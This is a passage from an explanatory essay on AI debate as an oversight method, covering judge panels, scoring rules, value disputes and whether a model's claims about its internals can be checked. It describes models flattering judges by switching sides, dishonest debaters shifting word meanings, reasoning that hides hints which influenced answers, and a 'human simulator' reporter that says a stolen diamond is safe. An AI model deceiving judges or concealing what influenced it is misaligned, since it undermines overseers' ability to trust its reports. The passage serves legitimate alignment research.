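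*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same problem among judges that choose the better of two AI responses. More capable judges shared more of their errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used AI judges, in 21 combinations of models and prompts, to check labels for online shopping.

| Panel | Average correlation between errors | Worth how many independent judges? |
|---|---|---|
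| Nine models (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five smaller models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 combinations of models and prompts (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

A panel can still do better than each of its members, as the one in *SynthAVE* did, although Kohli's generally did not. A panel's accuracy also depends on more than its members' independence. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones into a panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, which chose the right response 91.5% of the time. The three leading models from different companies did so 93.3% of the time on the same questions.

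Groups of people seem to be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to between four and six independent judges on the same kinds of question. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged AI debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. By majority vote, groups were right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Most of that gain came from the debate, because individual verdicts after the debate were right 61.3% of the time. Letting people discuss the debate did not make them more accurate.

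Bowkis and colleagues also mention selecting and training judges, and using the Delphi method, a structured way for experts to compare and revise their opinions. They expect these measures to help but not to be enough.

### Written criteria and stated confidence

A developer could ask separately about the poems' rhythm, imagery and originality instead of asking which poem is better. Alice and Bob can then argue about one quality at a time, and judges are less likely to disagree just because they have different qualities in mind. The raters of the Persian texts and the professional evaluators used criteria of this kind. But Tutone and colleagues' AI judge also had a list of named qualities, and its judgments matched people's only weakly on the human stories.

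A judge also has to combine the scores on separate criteria into one verdict. If one poem scores 3 for rhythm and 1 for imagery, and the other scores 1 for rhythm and 3 for imagery, the winner depends on which quality matters more. A written rule can fix the weights in advance, which makes the verdict predictable, but the weights may still be wrong. A fixed rule also gives debaters a reason to tailor their writing to the scale.

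Criteria can also make judgments of research more consistent, and *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) gives some idea of how well AI judges apply them. AI judges compared research ideas 60 times on originality and 60 times on likely citation impact. They agreed with people about 72% of the time on originality and 77% on citation impact, where guessing would give 50%. This may be good enough to sort a large pile of proposals, but a debate that depends on one close comparison needs a more reliable judge.

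Judges can also say how confident they are on each point. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all verdicts. Raising the cutoff to 85 increased accuracy only to 75% and left 27.6% of the verdicts. Weighting the group votes by confidence raised their accuracy from 62.5% to 65.3%. A developer could give confident verdicts more weight in training and discard the rest. A debater could then learn to make judges feel sure, so developers would have to keep checking that more confident verdicts were still more accurate.

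Giving a confidence for each point doesn't solve the problem of the three studies. A judge who starts at even odds and looks at each study separately should be 75% confident every time. Those three answers fit a final probability of either 75% or 96%. The judge would also have to say how likely the second study would be to find a benefit if the vaccine didn't work and the first study had already found one by mistake. If the studies are independent, that chance would still be 30%. If they share the flaw with the window screens, it would be close to 100%. Debating that chance is much better than debating whether the evidence is "strong", though the judge may still get it wrong.

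### Rewarding sincere opinions

Judges may also hide their opinions, for example to agree with a famous critic. Like the reciprocal scoring of forecasts, peer prediction methods reward people by comparing their answers with those of others. The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed one of the best-known versions, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each person gives an opinion and predicts how many others will share it. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

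Suppose a large group of readers chooses between poems A and B. They all start out thinking it equally likely that 30% or 70% of readers prefer A. A reader who prefers A takes this as a sign that A is popular. By Bayes' rule, this reader thinks there is a 70% chance that A is the popular poem, and predicts that 58% of readers will choose it. A reader who prefers B predicts that 42% will choose A.

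The score for an opinion is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share, using the geometric mean. If 70% choose A, the average prediction for A is about 53%, so choosing A scores ln(0.70/0.53) = 0.28. Choosing B scores −0.43. If only 30% choose A, these scores are reversed. The reader who prefers A therefore expects

- 0.7 × 0.28 − 0.3 × 0.43 = 0.07 for saying A
- 0.3 × 0.28 − 0.7 × 0.43 = −0.22 for saying B

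The reader does better by answering sincerely, even without knowing which poem is more popular. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The method depends on a large group, shared starting beliefs and other people also answering sincerely. It gives little information about copies of one AI model that all give the same answer and know they will, because an answer whose actual and predicted shares are both 100% scores zero.

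If "better" means what readers like, the developer needs only sincere answers, which also help to establish what experts think. Sincere answers may not establish how much weight the three studies deserve, because a panel of sincere experts can be wrong about that. If none of them has thought of window screens, they will honestly say that the studies are independent, and the scoring gives them no reason to look further.

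A later method by Prelec and colleagues can sometimes find the truth when most people are wrong. It picks the answer that is more popular than the group predicted. For example, many people believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know that it is Harrisburg also expect others to get it wrong, so Harrisburg is more popular than predicted. In the vaccine debate, the method could help if a few experts had noticed the window screens and knew that most of their colleagues had not.

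## Can a debate end on a value question?

The city has 10,000 first doses, enough for one district. Alice wants to send them to Eastside, the poorest district, and Bob wants to send them to the harbour district, where they would prevent more cases. Their dispute is partly about fairness and partly about facts, and the debaters can address the facts before the judge rules on anything moral.

### Taking the facts out of the dispute

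Clinic records suggest that the doses would prevent 80 cases in Eastside and 150 in the harbour district. Alice replies that the records miss a third of Eastside's cases, because poor families see a doctor less often. A blood survey could check this, and if she is right, the Eastside figure rises to 120. The debaters might also dispute whether families will turn up, when the next shipment will arrive, and whether late treatment makes dengue deadlier in Eastside. If it were twice as deadly there, the doses would prevent more deaths in Eastside than in the harbour district, and Bob might concede.

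Suppose they settle all of this and the choice is between preventing 120 cases in Eastside and 150 equally serious cases at the harbour. The judge now has to decide whether a case counts for more when the person is poor. If an Eastside case counts *w* times as much as a harbour case, Eastside should go first when *w* is above 150/120, or 1.25. Someone who counts every case equally chooses the harbour. Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, choose Eastside if they set *w* above 1.25.

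This calculation also shows which facts are still worth arguing about. If the Eastside figure could be anything from 110 to 130, the break-even weight is between 1.15 and 1.36. A judge whose weight falls in that range, such as 1.2, needs a more precise Eastside figure, but a judge whose weight is 1 or 2 can rule immediately.

Some moral arguments can be split further. If Alice says that the city owes Eastside for decades of neglect, she may be making a factual claim that the city spent less on mosquito control there and a value claim that this created a debt. As David Hume observed, facts alone do not establish what ought to happen, so at least one premise about values always remains. The debaters may both accept that premise, and in the format that Barnes and colleagues tested, a claim that both debaters accept can stand without a ruling. If Alice and Bob both assume that only the number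 of cases matters, the judge never gets a chance to reject that assumption.

Facts and values are also harder to separate than the arithmetic suggests. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell say that values are entangled with a large number of facts, and that people building AI models cannot cleanly separate the two. For example, the word "neglect" both describes what the city did and condemns it. The debaters can replace the word with a spending figure, but somebody still has to decide that spending is what matters.

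### Four things the ruling could mean

Once the facts are settled, the judge's verdict for Eastside could report any of the following.

| What "Eastside should go first" means | What could show that it is wrong |
|---|---|
| The judge prefers this now | Evidence that the judge misspoke or was insincere |
| The judge would prefer this after long reflection | The result of a reflection that nobody can complete |
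| A group prefers this | A count of the group's views under an agreed rule |
| Eastside has the stronger moral claim | The moral facts, if anybody can find them |

### The judge's present preference

Thomas Hobbes wrote that people call good whatever they desire. A lot of AI training works as if something like this were true, because it rewards whichever answer raters prefer. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with values, finds that most never define values. It argues that optimising for preferences still implies a view of what values are.

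This reading suits debate because the judge has better access to the answer than anyone else. The judge defines the right answer, so the judge cannot be wrong in the way that a judge of a forecast can.

But preferences depend on wording. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers said one programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it. When they said 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% did. Alice could say that her plan protects 120 of the city's poorest people, and Bob that it leaves 30 more people ill. Both statements are true, and if the verdict depends on which one the judge hears last, training rewards debaters for their choice of words. A developer could show judges both wordings and discard verdicts that change, but this might exclude the closest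 questions.

A deeper objection is that people who disagree about the doses seem to contradict each other. If people making value judgments were only reporting their preferences, both sides could be right, and nobody could be mistaken in approving of slavery. *Justice After Identity* (2026) therefore treats preferences as evidence relevant to alignment but not as its final standard. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper subtitled *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, goes further and argues that even coherent, widely shared preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction.

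### What the judge would think after long reflection

Irving and Askell suggest defining alignment by the answer people would give if they knew everything, could think for as long as they liked, and had help avoiding their biases. They call this reflective equilibrium. The term comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it for the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree. Under this definition, a judge's current answer can be wrong, and a debate helps by supplying some of the missing reflection.

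It also turns the leaf into a forecast. "Eastside should go first" now means something like "this judge would favour Eastside after a thousand years of thought", and we will never observe an outcome to score that forecast against. A developer could try a shorter version by paying judges to spend a month reading and talking to people in both districts. The debaters would forecast what those judges will say at the end, and a proper scoring rule could reward them for accuracy. But the judges' views after a month may be a poor guide to what they would think after a thousand years, just as one month of dengue cases is a poor guide to two years of them.

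There may also be no single answer to forecast. Suppose a judge visits a crowded Eastside clinic and then reads the case for counting every patient equally. A second judge, who starts out identical, does the same things in the opposite order. The two could end up with different views, each stable and coherent. Irving and Askell acknowledge this worry and quote the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human being is "a neoclassically rational entity" trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. They reply that debate doesn't need people to have consistent values, because an exchange of arguments makes sense even if the judge relies on intuition and emotion. Their reply shows that a debate can take place, but not what its verdict measures.

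Coherent values aren't necessarily decent. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula whose aim is to make other people suffer. If reflection only removes inconsistencies and false beliefs, it would not change his aim.

### The view of a group

The vaccine programme affects the whole city, so one person's values seem a poor basis for it, even if that person has reflected carefully. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists "plural and contested values" among five bottlenecks in human supervision. Irving and Askell mostly discuss aligning AI with one person, because that is already hard enough, but they expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing even after reflection.

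A panel of judges therefore needs a rule for combining their views, and the rule can decide the outcome. Suppose five judges give an Eastside case weights of 1, 1, 1.2, 2 and 3. The break-even weight is 1.25, so three of the five prefer the harbour. But the average weight is 1.64, which favours Eastside. The average reflects how strongly the judges feel, but it rewards exaggeration. If the two judges with a weight of 1 both claimed a weight of 0, the average would fall to 1.24 and the harbour would win. The median avoids this, because neither judge can move it by claiming a lower weight, but it doesn't reflect how far the other judges are from the middle. Peer prediction can encourage judges to be sincere but doesn't determine which rule to use.

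With three options, even a simple majority can fail to give an answer. Suppose the city could also split the doses equally, and three judges rank the options as follows:

- Eastside, then an equal split, then the harbour
- An equal split, then the harbour, then Eastside
- The harbour, then Eastside, then an equal split

Two of the three panel members prefer Eastside to a split, two prefer a split to the harbour, and two prefer the harbour to Eastside. Irving and colleagues point out that if a judge can rank pairs of holiday destinations, two statements are enough to find the best one, because Bob can beat any inferior answer by naming a better one. But with this panel, Bob can beat whatever Alice names, so whoever answers second wins.

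Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules have related problems. If there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions. The rule must rank one option above another if everyone does, compare any two options using only how people rank those two, and not always adopt the same person's ranking. The theorem doesn't apply to averaging the weights, because averaging uses more than rankings, but averaging assumes that one judge's "2" means the same as another's.

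A fair rule can still produce an unfair result. *Justice After Identity* warns that a system can reflect the values of the majority and impose serious burdens on minorities. If a tenth of the city's people live in Eastside, about 35% of randomly chosen panels of ten will have no one from Eastside. The city could reserve seats for Eastside, but deciding how many seats to reserve is another value question.

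A group could look for wording that everybody accepts instead of choosing a winner. An early attempt was the Habermas Machine, described by Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several group statements, another model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks one. The members criticise that statement, and the system drafts revised versions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their groups were less divided afterwards.

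But agreement on wording may not settle what to do. Everybody might accept "the first doses should reflect both need and fairness", and the driver still wouldn't know where to take them. A moderate statement can also hide people's incompatible values, a danger that *Justice After Identity* calls alignment-induced consensus.

Pressure to agree can also harm a panel's judgments. In their 2026 experiment on factual claims, Carro and colleagues formed panels of three judges, all copies of one AI model, and gave them different initial beliefs. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 53.8% of the judges in the minority changed their answers, compared with 5.1% of those in the majority. The panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. On a value question, researchers could not detect such harm by measuring accuracy.

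If the answer to a question depends on a disagreement between people, Irving and Askell would have the AI system choose an action that is reasonable either way, or leave the matter to further human deliberation. They regard inaction as a usually safe fallback. In the city's case, keeping the doses in the freezer until everybody agrees would prevent no cases, whereas an equal split might prevent about 135 and give each side part of what it wants.

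### A moral fact that the judge may get wrong

Moral realists, such as Derek Parfit and David Enoch, believe that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. Realism explains why people who approved of slavery seem to have been mistaken and not just different from us. It also means that the judge of a debate about values is trying to find out whether a claim is true, as in other debates.

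*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, includes "moral blind spots" among the sources of systematic error in human ratings. It assumes that the quality of an AI system's output is knowable in theory, even if nobody can tell at the time. That is a mild assumption for a computer program, but for the choice between Eastside and the harbour, it would require something like a moral fact, or at least a definite answer that reflection would reach.

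The main objection is that people may have no reliable way to find such facts. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that use the evolutionary origins of our values to cast doubt on them. In one of the best-known versions, Sharon Street (2006) argued that evolution favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, such as loyalty to their own group, whether or not those attitudes were true. If there are independent moral facts, it would then be a remarkable coincidence for our attitudes to match them. Realists can reply that evolution also produced our ability to reason, which people have used to criticise group loyalty.

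If the objection is even partly right, adding judges could make the verdict less reliable. Suppose eleven judges err independently and each has a 60% chance of getting a moral question right. Their majority is right about 75% of the time, but only about 25% of the time if each judge's chance is 40%. On factual questions, a developer can test the judges on known answers to see which case applies. But Irving and Askell say that good in this objective sense "is not yet available as a target for AI training", whatever one thinks of the philosophy.

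### Can debate correct a moral bias?

In 2018, Irving and colleagues doubted that people can be argued out of mistaken moral sentiments, and they proposed an experiment to test this. Researchers would choose a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, then see how the bias changes as the debate goes from one step to two or three.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives a way to measure bias in judges' decisions without knowing all the right answers. In one study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers, randomly assigning names that sounded White or African American. Otherwise identical résumés received different numbers of replies depending on the name. In a debate version, the judge would decide whether to call the applicant back. Nobody knows which applicants deserve a job, but most people agree that the name should make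 no difference, so the gap in callback rates between the two groups of names measures the bias.

Suppose that after one statement, judges call back 10% of applicants with one kind of name and 7% of those with the other. If the gap shrinks from three percentage points to one after a reply and a counter-reply, debate has helped. This might happen because an argument against an applicant's name sounds so plainly racist that judges decide to ignore the name. But the gap could also grow. Irving and Askell mention that an AI system might learn to express policy arguments in coded racial language, and a debater who talks about "fit" could give a biased judge a respectable reason to reject an applicant. Judges who know they are in an experiment may also hide a bias they would show at work.

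As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists measuring judges' biases, and whether debate reduces them, as future work. Their 2026 experiment came closer, because debate corrected some people's false beliefs. But the claims were factual and every debate had three rounds, so the results can't show how a moral bias changes with each step.

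Irving and Askell expect debate to act as an amplifier. A judge who is willing to correct a bias once somebody points it out could reach better verdicts than before, while one who welcomes arguments that support the bias could reach worse ones. They leave open whether people judge well enough for the good case, and want social scientists to find out:

- how well untrained people judge debates, and whether training helps
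- whether anybody can pick out good judges in advance
- whether skill on one subject carries over to others
- which questions and styles of debate people judge best
- whether teams judge better than individuals

They draw on research on superforecasters, which also found that brief training improves ordinary people's forecasts, and hope that similar work could produce "superjudges". This is harder for value questions, because forecasters can be scored against outcomes and value judgments can't. A developer who selects judges by their agreement with ethicists, or with other judges, is also choosing whose values count. Consistency is a safer test. A good judge should give the same verdict if the names of the two districts are swapped, and the developer can check this without deciding which district has the better claim.

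### Debating moral dilemmas without an answer key

Experiments on debate mostly use questions with known answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studied training on mathematics, warns that results may differ on tasks involving value judgments. The 2025 study by Carro and colleagues is unusual because it used subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. One asks whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction.

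The researchers began with 300 questions and four AI models: o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each model every question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which every model's answer stayed the same. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. All of these models are far behind those of late 2026.

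Before some debates, a model could choose which side to defend. The researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief, such as a vengeful judge for a model that put duty above retribution. All four models then changed sides much more often than without a description. They seem to have been trying to flatter the judge, but the result doesn't show that this works, because the real judge had no such outlook and was told to be objective.

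Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In the sequential format, one debater saw the other's latest argument before replying. In the simultaneous format, both wrote at once, each model argued both sides, and the judge saw the arguments in both orders. The researchers also tested consultancy, in which one model defends an answer and the judge questions it.

Speaking order strongly affected who won in the sequential format. The second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings of models. The researchers could identify this as an error without knowing the right answers, because speaking last does not make a debater's answer better.

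Carro and colleagues also measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. In simultaneous debates, o3 scored 111, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 13, GPT-4o scored −35 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored −88. At those ratings, o3 would be expected to beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 76% of the time. All four models had higher ratings when they defended what they believed. The researchers see this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, if lying means arguing against one's own belief.

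There is another possible explanation. The models shared many values. When a question set obeying the law against keeping a promise, for instance, they consistently chose the law. If the judge shared those values too, a debater arguing sincerely would usually also be arguing for what the judge already thought. The judge's verdicts on each question were certainly stable, whoever was arguing:

| Format | Verdicts per question | Average share for the more popular side | Expected from coin tosses |
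|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role. One side may also have had better arguments, especially on easy questions such as whether a personal trainer should invent qualifications. They could have separated these explanations by asking the judge for an opinion before each debate, as they did in 2026.

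The researchers had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare individual arguments without knowing who had written them or what the writer believed. It rated arguments *against* the writer's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one rejects may take more elaborate work, as lying does for people, though they are unsure whether this applies to AI. A judge who scored arguments on clarity and evidence might therefore favour the less sincere debater.

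No person judged any of these debates, but other research shows that AI can move people's moral views. In 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT either for or against sacrificing one life to save five. People's judgments followed the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, but most said they would have judged the same way without it. In a much larger study of political opinions (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025), the methods that made AI models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

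In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask how alignment should deal with values that change through contact with AI. In the vaccine debate, a developer could at least measure how much of the change comes from the debater's skill. One group of judges would hear the stronger model argue for Eastside, and a similar group would hear it argue for the harbour. If 65% of the first group and 40% of the second chose Eastside, the gap of 25 percentage points would be due to which side the stronger model argued, regardless of which district deserved the doses.

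## Can an AI's claim about its own internals be checked?

The city's prompt names the vaccine's maker, and Bob accuses Alice of favouring a name she recognises. Alice answers, "The maker's name in the prompt did not affect my advice." Unlike a human adviser, Alice is a program that the developer can copy, rerun and inspect internally. How much that helps the developer check a claim about her internals depends on the claim.

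| Kind of claim | Example from Alice | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | "The maker's name did not affect my advice." | Run the model again with a different name |
| Knowledge | "I didn't notice that the three studies share a flaw." | Search the model's internal numbers for signs of the information |
| Motive | "I wanted to protect children, not to please the health officer." | No agreed test |

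Rerunning Alice with different prompts can provide evidence against some motives. If she changes her advice whenever the prompt says that the health officer opposes the vaccine, concern for the children probably wasn't her only motive. But several motives may fit every result, and it isn't clear what it means for a language model to have a motive at all.

### Running the model again

Suppose the developer gives a copy of Alice the city's question 30 times with the maker's real name and 30 times with an invented one. One run of each wouldn't be enough, because a model's output is partly random. The copy recommends the vaccine 24 times (80%) with the real name and 15 times (50%) with the invented one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 7 to 53 percentage points, so the judge can reject Alice's claim.

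The judge would learn less from a tie. If the copy recommended the vaccine 18 times under each name, the real name could still be changing the rate by up to about 25 percentage points in either direction. The developer would need about 1,560 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55%. That is far easier than recruiting thousands of children for a trial, but the debaters first have to agree on how large an effect matters, as with the one-dose claim.

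The test also measures a tendency and doesn't explain a single answer. About 80 of 100 runs with the real name recommend the vaccine, compared with 50 of 100 without it. The name accounts for at least 30 of those 80 recommendations, but nobody can tell whether the advice the city received was one of them. A leaf about how the name affects Alice's advice in general is easier to judge than one about how it affected her advice on Tuesday.

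The two prompts should differ only in the name. A real company may have a good safety record, which is a sensible reason to trust its vaccine, so both prompts should describe the same record. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) used this kind of control when it asked three language models to recommend one of ten skincare products. The products had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredient description, but one had a real brand name and nine had invented names. With 20 to 30 repetitions per condition, in English and Chinese, no model recommended an invented brand.

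AI agents can now run such tests at scale. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that finds odd behaviour in a model, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures what changes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program that produced random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. The program called its two inputs "max" and "min", though its results could be higher than "max". When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers. A full investigation cost about one or two dollars.

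The developer still needs to run the test even if it tells Alice to ignore the name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favoured themselves much more when the prompt gave their true identity, and that telling them to be neutral did little to stop this.

### When the debaters can see each other's activations

Bob may be able to learn more about Alice than the judge can. Between reading a prompt and producing an answer, a neural network computes long lists of numbers called activations. Irving and colleagues suggested giving each debater the other's activations from earlier turns, because they thought good play would be easier to learn if neither side could hide its thinking. Training would treat these activations as fixed, so that Alice doesn't learn to adjust her own to manipulate Bob.

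They expected this to make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute." Suppose Alice knows that the name swayed her and denies it. Bob can see this in her activations and accuse her of lying. But a dishonest Bob would make the same accusation against an honest Alice. The judge can't read activations, so the judge hears an accusation and a denial in both cases.

Bob's discovery helps if he can turn it into something the judge can check. If Alice's activations show that she responds to one company in particular, he can ask for a rerun with that company's name. The discovery helps less with a claim about knowledge or motive, because there may be no rerun that would test the claim.

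### Questioning a frozen copy

Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination because dishonest debaters kept changing what their words meant. One of their physics debates was about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows.

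The argument uses "displacement" in two senses. The remaining ice pushes aside more water than before, but the ice and air together do not. If the honest debater denies that displacement increases, the opponent can claim to have meant only the ice. If the honest debater denies that the tub overflows, the opponent can switch back to meaning the whole iceberg. It is difficult to explain this switch to a judge in a few hundred characters.

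The honest debater can instead question a copy of the opponent, frozen just after it made the argument. Does "displacement" cover the ice and the air, or only the ice? There are three ways the copy can respond:

- **Only the ice:** the displacement of the ice does increase, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. The honest debater attacks that step.
- **The ice and the air:** the total displacement does not increase, because the air escapes instead of sinking. The honest debater attacks the claim that it does.
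- **No clear answer:** the honest debater rephrases the question and, if the copy is still evasive, quotes its reply to the judge.

The copy doesn't know which part of the argument will come under attack, so it can't pick whichever meaning is convenient. If it gives different meanings on different occasions, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

Consistent answers show that a debater is sticking to one position, which may still be false. Ten frozen copies of Alice may all deny that the maker's name affected her advice because they share a blind spot.

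A contradiction can also look worse than it is, because the rules let a debater ask a question about ten times and choose which answer to show. If the copies give a stray answer 5% of the time, Bob has a 40% chance of getting at least one stray answer in ten tries. The judge should therefore see how often each answer came up.

Cross-examination is more useful here if Bob asks for a prediction, such as whether Alice would give the same advice about an unknown company's vaccine. The developer can then test that prediction. Because the frozen copy answered beforehand, Alice can't reinterpret her claim to fit the result.

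### When a model reports what people would believe

A developer could also train a model to answer questions about what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this might fail, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a security camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture. The predictor can forecast that picture correctly only if it has somehow registered the tampering, but people watching the screen would still see a diamond.

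The developer adds a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions like "Is the diamond still there?" The reporter trains only on cases people understand, because they can't label the others. Two very different kinds of reporter would do well on those cases: a direct translator, which puts the information in the predictor's computations into human terms, and a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

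The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers as long as people can tell what happened, so training doesn't clearly favor the direct translator. Human mistakes can even make training favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training cases, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator only 990. The difference becomes dangerous when a thief later steals the diamond in a way that people don't understand, because the human simulator then reports that the diamond is safe.

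The same could happen with the maker's name. If Alice's advice cited only trial data, a careful reader would conclude that the name had not influenced it, and a human simulator would give the same answer whatever the activations contained.

Debate doesn't automatically solve this, even though Bob has a reason to expose Alice. Suppose both debaters know that the thief took the diamond by exploiting an effect in the camera's electronics that no human understands. If Bob says so, Alice can point to the diamond on the screen and ask for proof. Bob has no proof the judge can follow, so he loses, and training teaches him not to raise the matter again. Both debaters then do best by making only arguments the judge would believe. Seeing each other's activations doesn't help, because each already knows what the other knows.

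Christiano and colleagues accept that debate could teach people a great deal, and for the sake of argument they assume it works as well as anyone hopes. They worry that training may find knowledge with far fewer resources than people need to explain it. A future model might predict how proteins fold, while a model that could also explain each prediction might take far more resources to build. If people lack those resources, a reporter that simulates the best-informed person they are able to train will pass every check and still miss knowledge that the predictor has learned.

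Imitative generalisation searches for human-readable beliefs that fit the data, and it might find that knowledge more efficiently. But the beliefs that best predict the video might not include anything people can recognise as a diamond, and then people couldn't use them to answer the question.

These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, even if most real models would learn to translate honestly. As a partial remedy, they consider having a person operate the vault, secretly tamper with the camera and then label what happened. In much of the experimental work on models' self-reports, researchers similarly plant something in the model or its prompt so that they know the right answer.

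### Do models disclose what influenced them?

Many recent models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before answering. To test whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In experiments that *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews, models usually chose the hinted answer and gave other reasons for it.

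*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier tests found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates depend on how researchers count acknowledgements, and three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

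Models are often less candid in the answer a user sees than in their reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases from the same set of questions and found that they diverged in 55.4% of them. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate of acknowledgement in Young's study, but its reasoning and visible answer diverged in 92.5% of cases. A judge should therefore see Alice's reasoning as well as her final advice.

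*Value Leakage* (2026) examines whether a model's own values bias its answers, including answers about the company that made it, which is closer to Bob's accusation. On a question about an AI bubble, Claude models sometimes mentioned a conflict of interest but not its effect on their answer. On a question about a tweet, the models' reasoning mostly didn't mention any possible bias.

The more often Alice's reasoning mentions real influences, the more a judge can infer when it doesn't mention the maker's name. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and the reasoning never mentions an influence that wasn't there. If it mentions 25% of real influences, the omission lowers the chance that the name mattered only from 50% to 43%. If it mentions 89.9%, the chance falls to 9%. For the judge to be 99% confident that the name didn't matter, which is about the confidence Barnes and Christiano found judges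 often needed, the reasoning would have to mention 99% of real influences.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a reasonable objection to counting mentions of a hint. A model may mention a hint while checking its final answer even if the hint never influenced that answer. Its reasoning can also be faithful without mentioning the hint, so an omission doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is false. But the judge of this leaf needs to know whether one particular thing influenced the answer, and an omission doesn't settle that.

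Training could make disclosure rarer. Young cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, but they still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Debaters are also trained with reinforcement learning, and one who admits to being swayed by a brand name will probably lose.

### Can a model detect changes inside itself?

Asking Alice about the name assumes that she can observe her own workings. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested a simple version of this ability at Anthropic. Lindsey recorded the activations for a concept such as "dust", added them to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The model succeeded only if it named the concept and had reported the injection before the word appeared in its answer, because otherwise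 it could have inferred the injection from its own words.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most favourable injection strength and location. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model said it noticed nothing and added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey warns that even when the model succeeded, it may have made up details such as how the thought felt.

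What a model reports about its internals depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its activations showed signs that it had detected one. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the share of injections the model reported rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

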